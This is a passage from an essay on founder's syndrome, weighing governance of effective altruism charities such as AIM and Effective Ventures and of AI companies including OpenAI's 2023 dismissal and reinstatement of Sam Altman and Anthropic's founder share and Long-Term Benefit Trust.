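AIM's arrangement goes against some standard advice. The Texas Commission on the Arts calls it good practice to discourage or limit contact between a departing founder and the new director, but AIM's new chief executive answers to a board on which both founders have seats. But an insider took over and the founder stayed in some role, the combination with the best results in the Bridgespan study. If Savoie joined the board as an ordinary director and not as its chair, he also avoided the position that caused trouble for Wendy Kopp at Teach For America.

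The selection was less independent than it could have been. AIM announced Kagel's appointment in the name of both the board and Savoie, which suggests that he helped choose her, whereas Barr and Kislenko would keep a founder off the hiring committee. AIM also said it had looked for someone who would retain the core elements that made it unique, which is reasonable but slightly at odds with the offer of radical departures.

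None of this amounts to founder's syndrome. Savoie set a date more than eight months ahead, the search was open, and someone else took over on that date. An example of the two founders defeating a major change that Kagel and most of the other directors wanted would be evidence of the syndrome. Savoie's handover also shows that a founder-led EA organization can find a successor, so the prediction of a zombie organization looks less like a general rule. But AIM had more than one experienced executive by then, and a three-person charity might not.

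### One board over many projects

The best-known complaint about an EA board has little to do with founders. In December 2022, Ludwig's *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* objected that Effective Ventures legally controlled many organizations that looked independent, including the career adviser 80,000 Hours and the donation group Giving What We Can. The same five trustees oversaw them all. In July 2021, one of Effective Ventures' funds had granted $177,000 to another of its projects, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ludwig at first suggested that the structure was meant to centralize control over EA strategy, but later corrected the post to say that it was meant to share operations and oversight.

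Giving What We Can replied that it set its own strategy and raised its own money. Its representative estimated that many ways of separating would set it back one or two years. The projects had joined largely for help with payroll, accounting and legal work. This help was useful, but it did not address the concern about conflicts of interest.

One of the five trustees, William MacAskill, had cofounded the charity. But Ludwig's complaint would have applied to any five trustees. Non-founders would have caused the same harm, so the complaint fails that check for founder's syndrome. The problem was close to the reverse of founder's syndrome. Zachary Robinson became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, an important source of EA funding. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson writes that neither the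 British nor the American charity had a chief executive until the collapse. Volunteer directors made decisions for around a dozen projects. They gave more time than most nonprofit directors, but too little for each project, and no single executive was responsible for the whole.

Both boards turned over completely in the following years, but the reforms still ended with a decision to close the umbrella organization. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) records that four projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for the Governance of AI, became independent between November 2024 and April 2025. The charity expects to wind down in 2026 or later. In 2023 it adopted a written scheme setting out which powers the board delegates to project leaders, much like the document Davidmanheim's commenter proposed.

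Projects that become independent no longer share a board, so each needs its own directors. If each project leader recruits a few friends, the breakup could replace one overstretched board with several that defer to their leaders.

### Recruiting directors without discouraging founders

Open recruitment would make that less likely. The Forum post *Open board recruitment should be a norm* presents it as ordinary good governance. One argument in the discussion is that more than a century of experience with nonprofits supports the practice, and that EA is unlikely to be an exception. An academic with no ties to EA organizations agreed, adding that outside directors would reduce perceived conflicts of interest and bring knowledge from traditional charities.

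Robinson's experience suggests that finding such people is difficult. Effective Ventures began to give more weight to operational experience and less to philosophy and familiarity with EA, but it still needed directors who understood the movement. The work also took a lot of time and exposed directors to public criticism. Advertising a seat changes little if the founder makes the final choice, so the existing directors should run the selection, and at least some of them should be independent of the founder.

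*AI safety undervalues founders* raises the opposite worry, that the AI safety field does too little to encourage people to start organizations. The post argues that if good ideas are scarce, funders should back many attempts in the hope that a few succeed. It dismisses the fear that rapid growth would lower standards, because grantmakers and selective training programs can turn away weak applicants. One critic agreed that many more people should start organizations but thought the arguments were weak, and noted that the obvious examples of AI safety founders include those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether the field gains from more founders therefore depends heavily on which organizations they start.

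If people treat every founder as a governance problem, some good founders may decide not to start organizations. Oversight need not deter them if it grows with the organization. Karnofsky advises a year-old nonprofit with three employees not to spend much energy on its board. He thinks two or three people the founder trusts are enough, ideally people trusted to fire the founder if that became the right thing to do.

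## Does it explain leadership crises at AI companies?

Commentators on AI companies rarely use the term "founder's syndrome," even when they describe something like it. Sundberg (2024), in *Altman, Musk, and the dangers of superstar CEOs*, writes about superstar CEOs, a broader category that could include hired executives. In the best-known case, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed a founder and had to take him back four days later. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* argues that much of the commentary on this case put too much emphasis on individuals in explaining a failure of governance.

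### OpenAI in November 2023

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. It later created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept legal control, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote on who ran the company. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were founders: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the president and board chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work at OpenAI.

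On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned the same day. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Fortune (2023) reported that the company then told employees the decision resulted from a "breakdown in communications" and had nothing to do with malfeasance or with its financial, business, safety or security practices.

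Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The AI expert Gary Marcus wrote that he felt sick to his stomach (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman*). Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, took the other side in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* and blamed misplaced concern about existential risk.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter saying they might accept unless the directors resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) lists its members as D'Angelo, the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024.

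### What came out later

In a May 2024 podcast interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner alleged that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund.

The journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, as summarized in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), adds complaints from Altman's own executives. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told the board that Altman's management had caused years of dysfunction, with Brockman going around her directly to Altman. Sutskever sent Toner self-deleting documents that accused Altman of lying. By this account, directors also found that Altman had misrepresented safety approvals for improvements to GPT-4 and had not told them about a Microsoft test in India.

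Murati has described her part differently. In March 2024 she wrote that she had never approached the board about Altman, and that when individual directors asked for her views, she told them only what she had already told Altman. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Musk, that for at least a year he had considered proposing Altman's removal, and that he had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

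In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described more of the documents in The New Yorker, including memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who later cofounded Anthropic. They called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations," according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever and Amodei now lead companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason for caution, but they compiled the memos while they still worked there.

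OpenAI has answered such allegations by pointing to a review by the outside law firm WilmerHale, completed in March 2024. The review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to Altman's dismissal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). According to OpenAI's summary, the directors acted within their authority but rushed the decision and didn't give Altman a chance to respond. It also said his conduct did not require his removal. Altman said he should have handled a dispute with one former director with more grace. Because OpenAI published only a summary, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers disbelieved the allegations or thought them too minor to justify dismissal.

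### Was it founder's syndrome?

Altman had no controlling shares, and four directors could dismiss him, so his formal power was ordinary. But he returned after they dismissed him, which dismissed chief executives normally do not do, and this shows exceptional informal power. The directors were willing to replace the chief executive, as Karnofsky thinks directors should be, but they could not enforce their decision.

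The reversal damaged OpenAI's governance, because later directors know what happened to the ones who dismissed Altman. But it would be circular to use the reversal both as proof of Altman's control and as the only harm from that control. The alleged withholding of information would be a separate harm, since a board cannot supervise what it does not know about. The claims about the GPT-4 approvals and the India test are specific enough to check against minutes and emails. Until someone publishes those records, the claim of harm rests on the accounts of people who fell out with Altman. Several people made similar accusations, but not fully independently, since Sutskever testified that much of his material came from Murati.

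The hardest check is whether a non-founder would have caused the same trouble, and the employees' financial interests are one reason to think so. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. An engineer with $2 million in shares had a good reason to sign the letter whatever she thought of Altman. A hired chief executive who had arranged the same sale and the same partnership with Microsoft would have had much of the same protection.

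Employees have also rescued a chief executive who was not a founder. In 2014 the board of Market Basket, an American supermarket chain, dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, a grandson of the founder. Workers walked out and customers stayed away until Demoulas returned and bought out the relatives who opposed him.

Sutskever's experience is further evidence that founding a company is not enough to command its staff. He was also a cofounder, and one of the best-known scientists in the field, yet almost the entire staff opposed the decision he had supported. Unlike Sutskever, Altman was chief executive and had the relationships with investors.

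But Sutskever's testimony also partly supports the diagnosis. If Altman had been safe for years because most directors were his friends, the board was weak in the way Kislenko describes in writing about founders who choose their boards. This is only one witness's view of his colleagues, though, and a popular hired executive might also have friends on the board.

The directors' inexperience is another explanation. They showed the staff no evidence and gave Microsoft almost no warning. Forced departures are also the least likely to succeed, as the Bridgespan study found. Toner has defended the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything he could to stop the directors if he had known their plans. If she is right, Altman's informal power caused part of the clumsiness blamed on the board. WilmerHale's criticism of the board's haste doesn't settle this, because a careful inquiry might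 have led to a better decision or given Altman time to prevent one.

OpenAI's legal structure would have caused tension under any chief executive. Its directors had to serve a mission, while investors and employees had no votes but could leave. In a paper, the law professor Jesse Fried and others compare OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream company with a board meant to protect its social mission. According to a summary by Governance Intelligence, they argue that the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman endangered investors' money and also weakened the safety mission it was supposed to protect. Most of the original directors left, and several prominent safety researchers left later.

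Founder's syndrome may describe OpenAI in 2023, but the evidence better supports a simpler description, that the company depended on a chief executive whom its staff and investors would not let the board remove. Being a founder may have made him harder to remove, but nobody has shown how much.

The last of the four checks is to identify what would count against the diagnosis. If the present board refused Altman something important and the refusal held, that would be strong evidence against it. The board has more explicit powers now than it had in 2023. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the corporation and can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. A safety committee within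 the foundation can block a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Many people sit on both boards, however, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote. Altman, or someone the company designates instead, still makes the initial decision that a model is safe enough to release. Aprill also noted that OpenAI has to publish little about its governance, so the committee could overrule Altman without outsiders finding out.

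Fried doubts that the arrangement is permanent. He told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to change the agreement behind the structure if it got in the way of a stock market listing, and that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

### Musk's bid for control in 2017

OpenAI's founders argued about Musk's control long before they argued about Altman's. In 2017 they decided that the nonprofit could not raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing power, and they discussed creating a company. According to a timeline OpenAI (2024) published while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, Musk demanded most of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk wrote at the time that he would have control at first but that this would change quickly.

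Sutskever, writing for Brockman as well, replied that it was a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to." The founders had started OpenAI partly because they feared that someone else might use powerful AI to rule, and he thought Musk's proposal would recreate that danger within the company. The same email questioned why the chief executive's title mattered so much to Altman. OpenAI rejected Musk's terms, and he left its board in early 2018.

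Musk never got the control he asked for, so this was not a case of founder's syndrome. But the email contains a good argument about founders who do get control. If another structure could do the same job without giving one person that power, there was no need to trust that person with it. This argument did not depend on showing that Musk would abuse his power.

The outcome also helps to explain why the attempt to remove Altman failed in 2023. In both disputes, the side that the researchers were willing to work for won. Sutskever and his colleagues could refuse Musk in 2017, despite the money he offered, because OpenAI could not build anything without them. In 2023 OpenAI still depended on its skilled staff, but they sided with Altman, so Sutskever lost.

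Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves at a charity's expense. The case made Sutskever's testimony and many early emails public, but it has not produced a ruling on the accusation. In May 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge agreed and threw out the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026). Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal.

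OpenAI's victory therefore does not show that Altman governed it well, and Musk's record makes him an awkward critic of one-man control. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the two men offered versions of the same flawed answer. Musk wanted to remove Altman and restore a purer nonprofit, though the cost of AI had already made that impossible. Altman wanted approval for a path that had led to the failures the nonprofit was supposed to prevent.

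### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's founders wrote their control into the company's charter. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. They and five others founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and all seven remain members of the company that holds the founders' special share. It is unusual for a board's chair to be both a relative and a subordinate of the chief executive. The arrangement resembles the charity in Kislenko's interviews where the founder's spouse chaired the board.

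The main counterweight is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), disclosed before its November 2026 stock market listing, the trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. The founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Anthropic told buyers of its shares that their votes would generally not affect the outcome.

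Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the special share carries no right to profits and that new stock cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

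The founders' ordinary shares are a much smaller part of the total. Each founder owns about 240 million. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so the seven founders together own about 10 percent. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 percent of Anthropic but still a majority of the general votes.

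In 2024 TIME reported that Brian Israel, a lawyer for Anthropic, had told people who asked that what happened at OpenAI could not happen there. Anthropic's S-1 filing makes that less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If so, they could reverse the trust's decisions by vote, without threatening to resign as OpenAI's employees did. That would be more orderly, but the trust still could not win a dispute in which founders and employees were on the same side.

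Critics also question how independent the trustees are. The founders helped select the first ones, and the law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the mission or compromise the trustees' independence. The current four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

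Anthropic's founders have great formal power with no fixed end date, so the company partly meets the first check. But none of these critics links that power to harm in the company's governance, growth or succession. Without such harm, the case for founder's syndrome fails, and only a disagreement about risk remains.

### Does founder control protect a safety mission?

The best reason for founder control is that shareholders might otherwise end the mission. Before the listing, people in effective altruism worried that an activist investor could buy enough shares to overrule the trust, install managers who cared only about profit and sell at a gain. The earlier rules let a large majority of investors end the trust's powers. Fried and his colleagues considered this an advantage over OpenAI's structure because it gave investors a way out, but someone who wants the mission to survive investor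 pressure would see it as a weakness. With 50.1 percent of the general votes, the founders can defeat such a campaign as long as at least four of them agree.

Stock market returns are of limited use in judging the arrangement. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites, American technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares after 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The voting structure may not have caused the difference, because strong companies can more easily persuade investors to accept weak voting rights. Returns also don't measure whether a company has kept its promises about safety.

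Founder control also does not protect Anthropic from its competitors. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own, and that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up the development of better AI. Anthropic wrote the filing when its founders had no need to fear a shareholder revolt. If competition pushes a company to take risks, a founder with a majority of the votes faces the same pressure as a hired chief executive.

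The 2017 argument against Musk applies here too. A share that lets founders protect a mission also lets them reinterpret it, and AI companies' missions are broad enough to allow this. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promising to serve humanity. Two founders could make opposite decisions about releasing a dangerous model and both cite that goal. Frazier saw nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires such a decision to go to the board.

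Dario Amodei has conceded part of the objection. When a television interviewer asked in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman to make such large decisions, he said that no one had and that he was deeply uncomfortable with so few people making them. His candor is welcome, but a year later Anthropic went public with a structure that lets seven people outvote all its other shareholders.

Seven founders are still safer than one, because any four can stop the others from using the share. This helps only if they sometimes disagree, and people who left one company together to start another may think alike on the questions that matter most. The trust is the better safeguard if its directors are willing to refuse the founders. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answers "kinda"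 when asked whether this fulfills the company's promise that the trust would elect a majority. The trust's directors have held that majority for only a few months, so they have had little time to show whether they will refuse the founders.
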